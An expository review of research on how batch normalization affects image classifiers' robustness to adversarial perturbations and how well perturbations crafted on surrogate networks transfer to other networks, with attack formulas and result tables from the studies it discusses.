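# Batch normalization and the transferability of adversarial perturbations

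## What batch normalization does and how transfer attacks work

Batch normalization (BN) is a neural network layer meant to keep the numbers passing through it at a steady scale. It subtracts a mean, divides by a standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Most convolutional image classifiers use it. An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has altered very slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier mislabels it.

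*Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (Galloway, Golubeva et al., 2019) reported that batch normalization (BN) makes an ordinarily trained classifier easier to attack. *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability* (Benz, Zhang and Kweon, 2020) reported the same effect and also found that adversarial examples computed on a network with BN are less likely to fool a different network. Judging either claim requires some familiarity with the BN layer, which behaves differently in training and in use.

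### The layer and its two modes

A convolutional network passes an image through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a set of channels. A channel is a grid of numbers (activations) recording how strongly one learned filter responds at each position in the image. For a single activation $a$ in one channel, BN computes

$$z = \gamma\,\frac{a-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+c}}+\beta$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are a mean and a variance for that channel, $c$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and $z$ is what the rest of the network receives. Each channel has its own scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$, called the affine parameters, which training adjusts along with the network's other weights. These parameters keep normalization from limiting what the network can represent, since setting $\gamma=\sigma$ and $\beta=\mu$ restores the original activation.

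Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced the layer to speed up training. Their classifier for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, needed 31 million training steps to reach 72.2% accuracy without BN and 13.3 million with it. With a higher learning rate and a few other changes that BN allowed, it needed 2.1 million. They thought BN helped by keeping the distribution of each layer's inputs from drifting as the earlier layers change. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) still describes the reason as a matter of debate, with a smoother loss function as one alternative explanation.

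During training, the network processes images in small batches, and BN uses batch statistics, where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the channel over every image in the current batch and every position in the grid. With 128 images and an 8-by-8 grid, each mean is taken over 8,192 activations. The network's output for an image therefore depends on which other images are in its batch.

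Nobody wants that from a finished classifier. At test time BN therefore switches to running statistics, which are averages of the batch means and variances, stored during training and from then on constant. (In practice these are usually exponential moving averages, in which recent batches count for most.) With constants in place, and ignoring $c$, the formula rearranges to

$$z = \frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\,a + \left(\beta-\frac{\gamma\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

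At test time, batch normalization is a fixed affine map. Wu and He (2018) even write in *Group Normalization* that no normalization is performed at this stage. The map has slope $\gamma/\sigma$, so backpropagation through the layer multiplies the gradient by this factor.

In inference mode, a batch normalization layer uses a running mean and variance for each channel. If these are 1 and 4, with $\gamma=1.5$ and $\beta=0$, the layer normalizes an activation of 3 to $(3-1)/\sqrt{4}=1$ and outputs 1.5. In the backward pass, it multiplies the gradient by $1.5/\sqrt{4}=0.75$. In training mode, the layer uses the mean and variance of the current batch instead. If these are 2 and 0.25, the same activation normalizes to $(3-2)/\sqrt{0.25}=2$ and the output doubles to 3, with the same learned parameters. The gradient is also no longer a simple multiple, because the activation affects the batch mean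 and variance, which adds further terms.

When a deployed classifier is attacked, its BN layers are normally in test mode. An engineer can then remove a BN layer that directly follows a convolution by multiplying each filter's weights by $\gamma/\sigma$ and adjusting its bias. The resulting network computes the same function and has the same input gradients, so the layer does nothing at test time that an unnormalized network (one with the same architecture, trained without normalization layers) could not also do. If BN makes a deployed network more vulnerable, it must therefore do so through the weights that training produces.

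For a single layer, $\gamma/\sigma$ is not a reliable measure of vulnerability, even though a small $\sigma$ magnifies gradients. Ioffe and Szegedy point out that multiplying the weights of the layer before BN by a constant changes neither the BN output nor the gradient with respect to that layer's input. For example, halving the weights also halves $\sigma$ once the statistics are updated, so $\gamma/\sigma$ doubles and exactly cancels the effect of the smaller weights.

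### Layer, group and instance normalization

Several other normalizers use the same formula as batch normalization but compute the mean and variance over different sets of activations. Wu and He describe them in a common notation that indexes each activation by image, channel, height, and width.

| Normalizer | Averages over | Separate mean and variance for each |
|---|---|---|
| Batch | images, height, width | channel |
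| Layer | channels, height, width | image |
| Instance | height, width | image and channel |
| Group | height, width, the channels in one group | image and group of channels |

*Layer Normalization* (Ba, Kiros and Hinton, 2016) introduced a method meant to work even with one example at a time. *Instance Normalization* (Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky, 2016) introduced one for image stylization, where removing each photograph's contrast helps. Wu and He's group normalization is the same as layer normalization when there is a single group, and the same as instance normalization when each group has one channel. They use 32 groups by default.

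"Group Normalization" proposed an alternative to batch normalization (BN) because BN needs reasonably large batches. On ResNet-50, a 50-layer classifier, BN gave an ImageNet error of 23.6% with 32 images per processor and 34.7% with two, while group normalization gave 24.1% in both cases. With 32 images per processor, layer normalization gave 25.3% and instance normalization 28.4%, so replacing BN at that batch size also reduces accuracy on unperturbed images.

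For attacks, it matters more that the three alternatives compute their statistics from the single input image, both in training and at test time. Because $\sigma$ changes with the image, these layers cannot be folded into the previous convolution, and an attacker's gradient must also pass through the mean and variance.

### How an attacker finds the perturbation

An attacker who could alter an image without limit could replace it entirely, so researchers set a budget $\epsilon$ for the size of the change. Let $x$ be the image, $y$ its correct label and $x'$ the altered copy. The copy is an adversarial example if the network gives it a label other than $y$ and it lies within a distance $\epsilon$ of $x$. An $\ell_\infty$ budget limits the change to each pixel value, while an $\ell_2$ budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, so the attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many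 pixels slightly.

How an $\ell_\infty$ budget compares with an $\ell_2$ budget depends on the size of the image, which makes robustness figures hard to compare. For pixel values between 0 and 1, Benz and colleagues allow 1/255 in $\ell_\infty$ and 0.25 in $\ell_2$ when they attack a network through its own gradients. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.25 spread evenly comes to slightly more than 1/255 per value. A 224-by-224 colour image from ImageNet has 150,528 values, so the same budget comes to about a sixth of 1/255 per value. Galloway and colleagues instead set the $\ell_2$ budget to their $\ell_\infty$ budget multiplied by the square root of the number of values, which makes the $\ell_2$ attack at least as permissive at any image size.

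Within the budget, the attacker looks for the copy with the highest loss $L$, the number that training tries to make small and that grows as the network's prediction gets worse. The simplest recipe is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big)$$

The attack moves every pixel value by the full $\epsilon$, up or down, whichever raises the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues justify this with a linear model. If the model has $n$ inputs whose weights have average size $m$, then shifting each input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign changes the output by $\epsilon m n$. The effect on the output therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though the change in each pixel stays small.

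Real networks are only roughly linear, so one large step can overshoot. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, take many small steps of size $\alpha$ and recompute the gradient each time:

$$x_0 = x,\qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\Big(x_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x_t,y)\big)\Big)$$

The clipping moves any pixel value that differs from the original by more than $\epsilon$ back to the nearest allowed value. The iterative attack is called iterative FGSM (I-FGSM) or the basic iterative method.

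Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed as the strongest attack that uses only gradients, has nearly the same form:

$$x_0 = x+u,\qquad x_{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\Big(x_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x_t,y)\big)\Big)$$

The starting offset $u$ is random noise within the budget, and $\Pi_\epsilon$ projects the image back to the nearest point inside it. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget, projecting and clipping are the same operation, so the random start is the only real difference from I-FGSM. In the $\ell_2$ version, the attacker steps along the gradient itself, scaled to a set length, and shrinks the perturbation whenever it grows longer than $\epsilon$. PGD has become the standard test of robustness, but researchers use the name loosely. For example, Galloway and colleagues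 ran what they call PGD without the random start, so their $\ell_\infty$ attack is the same as I-FGSM.

Attackers who care about fooling other networks often modify I-FGSM in one of these ways:

- The momentum variant (MI-FGSM), from Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, steps along a decaying sum of past gradients, which steadies the direction.
- The diverse-input variant (DI-FGSM) randomly resizes and pads the image before computing a gradient.
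- The translation-invariant variant (TI-FGSM) blurs the gradient, which approximates averaging it over shifted copies of the image.

### From surrogate to target

All of these recipes need the network's gradients. If the attacker has them, the attack is white-box, and the network's accuracy on the resulting examples is its white-box robust accuracy. An attacker without them can train or download another network (the surrogate), compute adversarial examples on it, and try them on the network they want to fool (the target). These examples often fool the target even when the two networks have different architectures.

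An attack's success on the surrogate is a poor guide to how well it transfers. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, used a ResNet-50 surrogate and allowed each pixel value to change by up to 16/255. This limit is common for transfer attacks but far larger than the one Benz and colleagues use for white-box tests. I-FGSM fooled the surrogate on 99.6% of images but fooled VGG-16, an older and simpler architecture, on only 36.5%. One-step FGSM fooled the surrogate on 49.2% and VGG-16 on 54.6%. Adding momentum to I-FGSM raised its success rates to 99.9% on the surrogate and 57.9% on VGG-16. A natural explanation for I-FGSM's poor transfer is that many small steps fit the perturbation to peculiarities of the surrogate that the target does not share.

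Papers report transfer in two ways. Galloway and colleagues give the target's accuracy on the transferred examples, so a lower number means a stronger attack. Benz and colleagues give the transfer success rate, which is the share of examples that the target misclassifies and is higher for a stronger attack. The two add up to 100% over the same images, so a target accuracy of 45% is a success rate of 55%. Unless the researchers first discard the images that the target already gets wrong, a target that mislabels 30% of untouched images starts with a success rate of 30% before any attack.

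The cleanest comparison therefore keeps the target and the test images fixed and changes only the surrogate. Some early figures from Goodfellow and colleagues lack this control. They trained two classifiers of handwritten digits, one with standard training (on ordinary images) and one with adversarial training (on adversarial examples computed afresh at each step, in their case mixed with ordinary images). Adversarial examples made on the first classifier produced an error rate of 19.6% on the second, while those made on the second produced 40.9% on the first. Adversarial training may have made a better surrogate or only a tougher target, and we can't tell which from these figures because both networks switch roles between the two measurements.

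The first claim is that, under standard training, a network with BN has lower white-box robust accuracy than the same architecture trained on the same data without BN. Galloway and colleagues reported double-digit percentage losses across five datasets. They also ran a small transfer experiment as a check on their white-box results. Benz and colleagues added the second claim, that a surrogate with BN yields a lower transfer success rate than the same surrogate without it.

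The combination is a little surprising at first, since a network easily fooled by attacks computed from its own gradients might seem a good source of attacks on other networks. Benz and colleagues argue that both effects arise because BN makes a network rely more on non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label but that a small perturbation can make useless or misleading.

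## How batch normalization changes a network's own vulnerability

Researchers have tested the first claim, that BN lowers white-box robust accuracy, on several families of network. Galloway and colleagues mostly used VGG networks, which are plain stacks of convolutions developed independently of BN. Benz and colleagues also tested ResNets, whose skip connections add each block's input to its output.

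### Accuracy under multi-step attacks

Both groups attacked with 20 steps of PGD. These are some of their results, in percent, with the network without BN first in each pair:

| Source | Images and network | Budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galloway and colleagues | SVHN, VGG8 | $\ell_\infty$, 0.03 | 92.6 / 94.5 | 27.1 / 10 |
| Galloway and colleagues | CIFAR-10, VGG8 | $\ell_\infty$, 0.03 | 87.9 / 88.7 | 52.9 / 35.7 |
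| Galloway and colleagues | CIFAR-10, WideResNet | $\ell_\infty$, 0.03 | 94.6 / 95.9 | 20.3 / 14.9 |
| Galloway and colleagues | ImageNet, VGG16 (top-5) | $\ell_\infty$, 0.01 | 90.4 / 91.5 | 32.8 / 22.0 |
| Benz and colleagues | ImageNet, VGG16 | $\ell_2$, 0.25 | 71.59 / 73.37 | 15.55 / 6.04 |
| Benz and colleagues | ImageNet, ResNet50 | $\ell_2$, 0.25 | 71.60 / 76.54 | 28.00 / 19.50 |
| Benz and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | $\ell_2$, 0.25 | 92.15 / 95.60 | 29.24 / 9.15 |

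Galloway and colleagues state their perturbation budgets in standardized pixel units. Going by the pixel ranges they list, a budget of 0.03 is about 4/255 on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and about 2/255 on CIFAR-10, and a budget of 0.01 on ImageNet is less than 1/255.

In every row, the network with BN is more accurate on clean images and less accurate under attack. The SVHN figures are averages over five training runs, and the 17-point gap has a standard error of about one point. With an $\ell_2$ budget, the SVHN network kept 22.0% accuracy without BN and 1.6% with it. The ImageNet networks are pretrained VGG models from the public library torchvision, which offers four depths, each with and without BN. BN lowered their top-5 accuracy under attack (the share of images whose correct label is among the five highest-scoring) by 8.5 to 11 points. Top-1 accuracy fell by only 2.4 to 4.2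 points, because it was already much lower under attack without BN.

Benz and colleagues compared nine pairs of networks, with and without BN, across SVHN, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They attacked each pair with PGD and with a variant that uses a different loss, both at an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.25 and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 1/255. The network with BN was less accurate under attack in all 36 comparisons, but the gap varied widely. For VGG16 on SVHN at 1/255, it was only 2.5 points (82.76% without BN and 80.24% with it). The gap was even smaller for VGG16 on ImageNet at the same budget, but there the attack reduced both networks' accuracy to nearly zero (1.79% without BN and 0.55% with it).

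The WideResNet comparison is the weakest in the table. A WideResNet is a ResNet with more channels per layer, and the version "without" BN uses Fixup, an initialization method that lets deep residual networks train without normalization. Galloway and colleagues' Fixup network still has one BN layer, just before the final classification layer, so the two networks differ in initialization and in how much BN they use. The gap under the $\ell_2$ attack is about one percentage point (9.4% against 8.3%). VGG8 with BN is also far more robust than either WideResNet, so architecture mattered more here than normalization.

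*Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025), a thesis, also deals with limiting how much each layer can stretch its input. Such limits on the convolutions can make a network more robust, but a BN layer after a convolution multiplies its output by $\gamma/\sigma$ and may undo the limit. The thesis reports that removing the BN layers made the networks more robust to attack but noticeably lowered test accuracy and made optimization harder.

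### Random noise

BN also tends to make networks more sensitive to random noise, although the evidence is less consistent. Galloway and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. This noise is many times larger per pixel than their attack budget, but its direction is random. VGG8's accuracy fell to 83.6% without BN and 78.1% with it on SVHN, and to 79% and 73% on CIFAR-10.

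On CIFAR-10-C, a benchmark with 19 kinds of image corruption at five intensities, networks with batch normalization (BN) made more errors than those without it on every kind of noise at every intensity, in all three architectures tested. The largest gap was for VGG13 under Gaussian noise, where average accuracy was 64.5% without BN and 43.6% with it. Averaged over all 19 corruptions, however, BN raised the error by only about two percentage points. For many of the blur and weather effects the difference was within the margin of error, and the WideResNet with BN did better on low contrast, snow and spatter. On ImageNet, BN helped the deeper VGG networks against noise. VGG16 scored 60.67% without it and 65.36% with it.

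So the noise results don't fully match the attack results. Galloway and colleagues suspect that BN makes networks rely more on surface texture, which noise destroys while leaving shapes and edges visible. That would fit the CIFAR-10 results better than the ImageNet ones.

### Why a single-step attack reverses the ranking

Benz and colleagues also attacked CIFAR-10 networks with the single-step FGSM. At 4/255 the networks with BN came out ahead:

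| Network | Accuracy without BN | Accuracy with BN |
|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | 32.51% | 40.86% |
| VGG16 | 23.26% | 51.28% |
| ResNet50 | 28.23% | 38.07% |

Someone who tested only with FGSM would conclude that BN is a defence. To see what goes wrong, write the loss after a small change $\delta$ to the image as

$$L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+\delta\cdot\nabla L(x)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta$$

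where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient turns as the image changes. FGSM picks the $\delta$ that makes the middle term as large as possible and ignores the last one. The middle term grows in proportion to the budget and the last term in proportion to its square, so a large single step is where ignoring curvature costs the attacker most.

Suppose that moving a distance $t$ along the attack direction changes one network's loss by $t-t^2/2$ and another's by $0.1t$, and that the budget allows $t$ to reach 4. FGSM goes to $t=4$ in a single step, which lowers the curved loss by 4, improving that network's prediction, and raises the straight loss by 0.4. An attack that takes steps of 0.5 and recomputes the gradient each time stops at $t=1$ on the curved loss, raising it by 0.5, and still raises the straight loss by 0.4. The network with the curved loss therefore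 looks safer under FGSM but is more vulnerable to the iterative attack.

Benz and colleagues attribute their FGSM results to BN making the loss less linear around each image, since FGSM depends on that linearity. They measure linearity by how well the gradient keeps its direction when the image changes slightly (LIGS).

Their PGD attack uses a budget of 1/255 and their single-step attack uses 4/255, so the results differ in budget as well as in the number of steps. For VGG16, accuracy under PGD is 63.18% without BN and 56.05% with it. Under the single-step attack, accuracy is another 40 points lower without BN but only five points lower with it, so the network with BN becomes the more accurate one. The larger budget alone is unlikely to explain this reversal, because Galloway and colleagues' 20-step attack on SVHN also had a budget of about 4/255, and the network with BN was still far less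 accurate.

When an attack fails on an image, a better one may still succeed, so measured accuracy is an upper limit on true robust accuracy. The best estimate is the lowest accuracy under any attack within the budget, which is why multi-step attacks are necessary here. Galloway and colleagues checked that their attack was strong enough by doubling the number of steps and halving the step size against a VGG16 with BN on CIFAR-10, which lowered its accuracy only from 28.9% to 28.5%. They also concluded from a transfer test that misleading gradients (gradient masking) weren't distorting the white-box comparison.

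### Other differences between the paired networks

BN changes how a network trains, so the two members of a pair usually differ in more than one way.

BN usually raises clean accuracy, and more accurate classifiers might be more fragile for reasons unrelated to normalization. The best control for this is a small experiment by Galloway and colleagues on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers, with and without BN in one of those layers. Clean accuracy was practically the same, at 97.95% without BN and 97.88% with it. Under a 100-step attack with a budget of 0.1, accuracy was 66.7% without BN and 22.9% with it. Higher clean accuracy can't explain this gap, which a single BN layer was enough to produce.

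BN also allows a higher learning rate, which could itself affect robustness. Both VGG8 networks in the table used a rate of 0.01 on CIFAR-10, and the gap between them was 17 points. When Galloway and colleagues raised only the BN network's starting rate to 0.1 and trained both networks for up to 350 epochs (passes through the training images) instead of 150, the gap was 15 points. Benz and colleagues list one set of training settings for each CIFAR-10 and SVHN architecture, and still find a gap. The effect therefore does not require a difference in learning rate.

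Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, found that networks become much more robust if ordinary training continues for a long time, and that BN layers hinder this gain. If so, how much robustness BN appears to remove depends partly on when researchers stop training. In Galloway and colleagues' longer run, VGG8 improved from 52.9% to 55.6% without BN and from 35.7% to 40.6% with it, so the gap did not widen, but they had also changed the learning rates.

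Depth raises a further problem, because many architectures don't train without BN at all. On SVHN, Galloway and colleagues' first attempt to train unnormalized VGG networks deeper than eight layers failed. On CIFAR-10 the limit was 13 layers, and even there one of ten random starts did no better than chance. They got these accuracies under the $\ell_\infty$ attack:

| VGG layers | Without BN | With BN |
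|---|---|---|
| 8 | 55.6% | 40.6% |
| 11 | 53.7% | 43.8% |
| 13 | 40.3% | 28.5% |
| 16 | did not train | 28.9% |
| 19 | did not train | 30.0% |

BN reduces robustness by 10 to 15 points at each depth where a comparison is possible. Going from 8 to 13 layers without BN also reduces it by about 15 points, so an 11-layer network with BN is slightly more robust than a 13-layer one without it. Adding BN to train a deeper network may therefore reduce robustness for both reasons, and only a comparison at equal depth separates the two effects.

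Torchvision's developers gave no training settings for the pretrained ImageNet networks. Galloway and colleagues take the consistent gap as a sign that the settings don't matter much, but the developers could equally have changed the same settings every time they added BN. The ImageNet ResNets that Benz and colleagues trained themselves are better evidence on this point.

These checks leave little doubt that adding BN during standard training lowers white-box robust accuracy in networks that researchers can train with and without it. The size of the drop is much less certain.

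### Proposed causes

Galloway and colleagues suggested that BN destroys information a classifier needs. Normalization gives every channel the same mean and variance over a batch, which erases any information in those two statistics. BN also makes each image's representation depend on the rest of the batch, so replacing one image slightly changes the representation of all the others, and further BN layers amplify the difference. In one demonstration, they passed points from two concentric circles through a random linear network with BN. The two classes had mixed by the 14th layer, whereas without BN they stayed separate at any depth.

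A deployed network uses running statistics, which weakens this explanation. Its output no longer depends on the batch, and BN becomes a fixed affine map that loses no information as long as its slope isn't zero. The batch effect could still matter by making training produce fragile weights, but the demonstration with random weights doesn't show that it does.

Galloway and colleagues' own measurements don't help much either. They estimated how much information the outputs of fully connected networks on MNIST carried about the input image. Among networks with BN, those whose outputs carried the least information had high clean accuracy and poor robustness, which contradicted their initial hypothesis. They suggested that these networks compress their input too much. But the outputs of unnormalized networks almost always carried a similar amount of information or less, and those networks were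 more robust, so compression alone can't explain the difference in robustness.

Another candidate explanation is gradient explosion. *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* (Yang, Pennington and colleagues, 2019) studied very wide, fully connected networks with random weights. In the limit of infinite width, the activations follow a Gaussian distribution, and one can calculate exactly how the covariances of the activations and the backpropagated gradients change from layer to layer. Yang and colleagues proved that with BN the gradient grows exponentially with depth for any non-constant activation function that leads the activations to a symmetric steady state. They observed such a state for nearly all common activation functions. Tuning the initial weights doesn't prevent this growth, because BN cancels their scale.

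For ReLU, the common activation function that sets negative values to zero, the squared length of the gradient grows by a factor per layer that approaches

$$\frac{\pi}{\pi-1}\approx 1.467$$

as the batch gets larger. The length itself thus grows about 4.6-fold over 8 layers and about 14,000-fold over 50. A large gradient with respect to the input means that a small change to the image can change the loss a lot, which is why Galloway and colleagues describe their results as consistent with this theory.

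The connection between this theory and adversarial vulnerability is fairly loose. The theory describes networks before training, with batch statistics and without skip connections. Yang and colleagues observed that after a single training step the gradients settle into a much narrower range. In addition, the gradient explosion comes from stacking many BN layers, whereas Galloway and colleagues' MNIST network lost 44 points with only one BN layer.

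Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026), in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, proved a related worst-case result. They constructed networks with BN that magnify the distance between two almost identical inputs by a factor that grows exponentially with depth, even though no weight matrix stretches its input. One input is a matrix of less than full rank (some of its columns are linear combinations of the others), and the other differs from it only slightly but has full rank. Each normalization can enlarge that difference. With a suitable linear classifier on top, the two inputs receive different labels.

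In Soleymani and colleagues' simulations, random nearby pairs of inputs showed no such growth, so only special pairs trigger it. An attacker does look for special pairs, but the rows of the theorem's matrix are different examples in a batch, and the normalization adapts to that batch, which differs from an attack on one image in test mode. The accompanying experiments use the rank of a single image and random noise. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, networks with BN often held up under weak noise and then lost accuracy abruptly, while matched networks without BN tended to decline more gradually. This agrees with the earlier noise results but doesn't directly test the theorem's mechanism.

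### Weight decay and image size

Ioffe and Szegedy had suggested that networks with BN need less weight decay, a form of regularization that adds a penalty on large weights to the training loss. Galloway and colleagues also tested how using less weight decay affects robustness, in response to a theoretical prediction that vulnerability must grow with the number of pixels.

For a linear classifier with two classes, the score of an image is $w\cdot x+b=\lVert w\rVert\,d(x)$, where $d(x)$ is the image's signed distance from the decision boundary. If $\lVert w\rVert$ is large, the loss is close to zero for any image even slightly on the correct side, so training does little to move the boundary further away. Weight decay keeps $\lVert w\rVert$ small, so images near the boundary still add to the loss and training widens the margin.

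In one experiment, MNIST digits were enlarged from 28 pixels wide to 56, 84 and 112 by copying pixels. In principle this needn't make a linear classifier more vulnerable. If each pixel becomes four copies and each copy gets a quarter of the old weight, the classifier gives the same scores as before and an $\ell_\infty$ attack can change them no more than before. Without weight decay, however, the accuracy of a one-layer model under FGSM fell from 53.9% to about a third of that at width 56 and a tenth of it at width 84. With weight decay adjusted to the image size, accuracy stayed within a relative 4% of its original value at every width.

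They then repeated the test on the network with two hidden layers, again with a budget of 0.1:

| Image width | Weight decay | Accuracy without BN | Accuracy with BN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | no | 66.7% | 22.9% |
| 56 | no | 53.2% | 8.6% |
| 56 | yes | 87.9% | 66.2% |
| 84 | no | 47.6% | 6.1% |
| 84 | yes | 87.9% | 65.1% |

Weight decay helps both networks and roughly halves the gap between them, from 45 points to 22 at width 56. It also reduces clean accuracy more with BN, to 93.3% at width 84, compared with 97.0% without BN. Weight decay may work less well with BN partly because BN cancels the scale of the weights just before it, so the effect on the margin has to come from layers that are not followed by a BN layer.

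Part of the vulnerability that people attribute to BN may thus come from the habit of using less weight decay with it, but this does not explain the remaining 22 points.

### Training on adversarial images only

All of these losses occurred under standard training. When Benz and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with adversarial images only, BN did not affect its robust accuracy or the local linearity of its loss function. They consider this reasonable because adversarial training discards non-robust features, which they argue BN otherwise helps a network learn.

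Sridhar, Sitawarin and Wagner (2021), in *Mitigating Adversarial Training Instability with Batch Normalization*, found that BN helps in adversarial training. Their CIFAR-10 network with five convolutional layers kept 39.20% accuracy without BN and 43.22% with it under 200 steps of PGD at 8/255. Under AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks, it kept 34.54% without BN and 39.44% with it. On MNIST with their largest training budget, the network without BN failed to train, while the one with BN did well.

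Sridhar and colleagues credit BN with making adversarial training more stable, especially at large budgets. This is consistent with Benz and colleagues' result if their network was easy enough to train that stability made no difference. Robust accuracy also improves less than clean accuracy, which rises from 65.05% to 75.52% on CIFAR-10. Under PGD, the network with BN still loses a slightly larger share of its clean accuracy than the network without it.

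The benefit does not always appear, even under adversarial training. Vlaar (2025), in *BatchNorm Layers have an Outsized Effect on Adversarial Robustness*, cites earlier evidence that removing BN can improve adversarial training, and Sridhar and colleagues' gain disappeared when they trained on a mix of clean and adversarial images.

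## Transfer from surrogates with and without batch normalization

Two groups have tested the second claim, that BN makes a network a worse surrogate, by crafting perturbations on networks with and without BN and using them to attack the same targets.

### VGG11 as the surrogate

Galloway and colleagues made this comparison first, to check their white-box results on ImageNet for gradient masking. Their surrogates were the two VGG11 networks in torchvision. They perturbed 2,048 validation images with ten steps of I-FGSM and measured how accurately deeper VGG networks classified the results. The figures are top-1 accuracies in percent, so a lower number means better transfer:

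| Target | Surrogate without BN | Surrogate with BN | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13 without BN | 37.8 | 58.2 | 20.4 |
| VGG16 without BN | 43.8 | 61.6 | 17.8 |
| VGG19 without BN | 47.9 | 64.4 | 16.5 |
| VGG13 with BN | 42.9 | 45.0 | 2.1 |
| VGG16 with BN | 49.6 | 54.1 | 4.5 |
| VGG19 with BN | 53.8 | 58.7 | 4.9 |

Removing BN from the surrogate lowers the top-1 accuracy of unnormalized targets by 16.5 to 20.4 points, but that of targets with BN by only 2.1 to 4.9 points. Top-5 accuracy drops by 8.7 to 10.8 points for unnormalized targets and by 2.4 to 3.0 points for targets with BN. With 2,048 images, each top-1 accuracy has a standard error of about one point, so the 2.1-point drop could be due to chance, but the drops of 4.5 and 4.9 points probably aren't.

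In Galloway and colleagues' figures, the unnormalized surrogate is stronger against all six targets. Their summary is easy to misread on this point because they attribute the small differences to "matching batch normalized networks", which sounds as if a surrogate with BN were the better choice against a target with BN.

Similarity between surrogate and target does seem to matter, though. Suppose that removing BN improves a surrogate by some general amount $g$, and that a surrogate gets an extra advantage $s$ against targets that are like it in having or lacking BN. Against an unnormalized target, removing BN then gains $g+s$. Against a target with BN it gains only $g-s$, because the surrogate gives up its similarity. For VGG16 this gives

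$$g=\frac{17.8+4.5}{2}\approx 11,\qquad s=\frac{17.8-4.5}{2}\approx 7$$

The general effect is about 11 points at all three depths, and the similarity effect is 6 to 9 points. This is only one way to split the numbers, but it explains why the gain against targets with BN could be small even if BN makes a surrogate much worse.

The most direct evidence on gradient masking comes from the two VGG11 networks. The unnormalized one keeps 58.8% accuracy on adversarial examples from its counterpart with BN, but only 1.2% on examples from its own gradients. Its own examples should not have been so much more effective if its gradients had been misleading. Galloway and colleagues rely on a different comparison, in which attacks from a network with BN on an unnormalized one leave 10.5 to 16.4 points more accuracy than attacks in the opposite direction. The surrogate and the target both change between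 the two directions, so this difference doesn't isolate the surrogate's effect.

### Targets from other families

Benz and colleagues tested the second claim more broadly. On ImageNet, they used VGG19 and ResNet50 as surrogates, each with and without BN, and attacked six targets: ResNet50, ResNet152, VGG19, DenseNet121, MobileNetV2 and Inception-v3. They report transfer success rates, so higher numbers now mean better transfer. Under I-FGSM, removing BN raised the average success rate from 51.3% to 64.5% for the VGG19 surrogate and from 74.2% to 90.3% for ResNet50.

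These averages understate the effect because each includes the surrogate's own architecture as a target. The VGG19 and ResNet50 surrogates with BN both score 100% on their own architectures, but those are white-box attacks. Attacks from the surrogates without BN have to transfer even to their own architectures, where they score 98.0% and 98.6%. Over the other five targets, the average rises from 41.6% with BN to 57.8% without it for VGG19, and from 69.1% to 88.7% for ResNet50. These gains are 16.2 and 19.6 points, compared with 13.2 and 16.1 over all six targets.

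The same correction applies to the other attacks, and to the VGG16 surrogate that Benz and colleagues used on CIFAR-10. Their other CIFAR-10 surrogate, ResNet18, was not among the six targets (AlexNet, VGG16, ResNet50, DenseNet, ResNeXt and WideResNet), so all six count. Each cell gives the average success rate in percent for the surrogate with BN, and then for the one without it:

| Attack | ImageNet, VGG19 | ImageNet, ResNet50 | CIFAR-10, VGG16 | CIFAR-10, ResNet18 |
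|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 41.6 → 57.8 | 69.1 → 88.7 | 72.8 → 87.0 | 71.4 → 89.6 |
| MI-FGSM | 55.4 → 68.0 | 79.4 → 90.9 | 80.9 → 87.4 | 79.6 → 89.3 |
| DI-FGSM | 56.8 → 66.3 | 89.4 → 96.4 | 78.4 → 88.0 | 77.5 → 89.6 |
| TI-FGSM | 52.1 → 63.2 | 72.8 → 90.1 | 69.8 → 88.9 | 67.8 → 90.9 |

The average of 57.8% that Benz and colleagues give for ResNet18 with BN under TI-FGSM is a misprint. The six success rates in that row average 67.8%, so removing BN gains 23 points in that case, not the 33 implied by the published figure.

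Excluding the white-box cells, 84 pairs of success rates differ only in whether the surrogate has BN. The surrogate without BN has the higher success rate in 83 of them. The exception is DI-FGSM from ResNet50 to VGG19, where the surrogate with BN succeeds on 96.9% of images and the one without it on 95.8%. DI-FGSM is the strongest of the four attacks when the surrogate is a ResNet50 with BN, and its success rates leave little room for improvement. From ResNet50 to ResNet152, for instance, removing BN raises the success rate only from 97.9% to 98.1%.

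With DI-FGSM and a ResNet50 surrogate, most of the remaining gain comes from Inception-v3, where success rises from 59.8% to 90.3%. The average over the other four targets rises by only about one point, from 96.8% to 98.0%. BN therefore makes little difference on targets that a strong attack already fools almost every time, but it still matters on a harder target.

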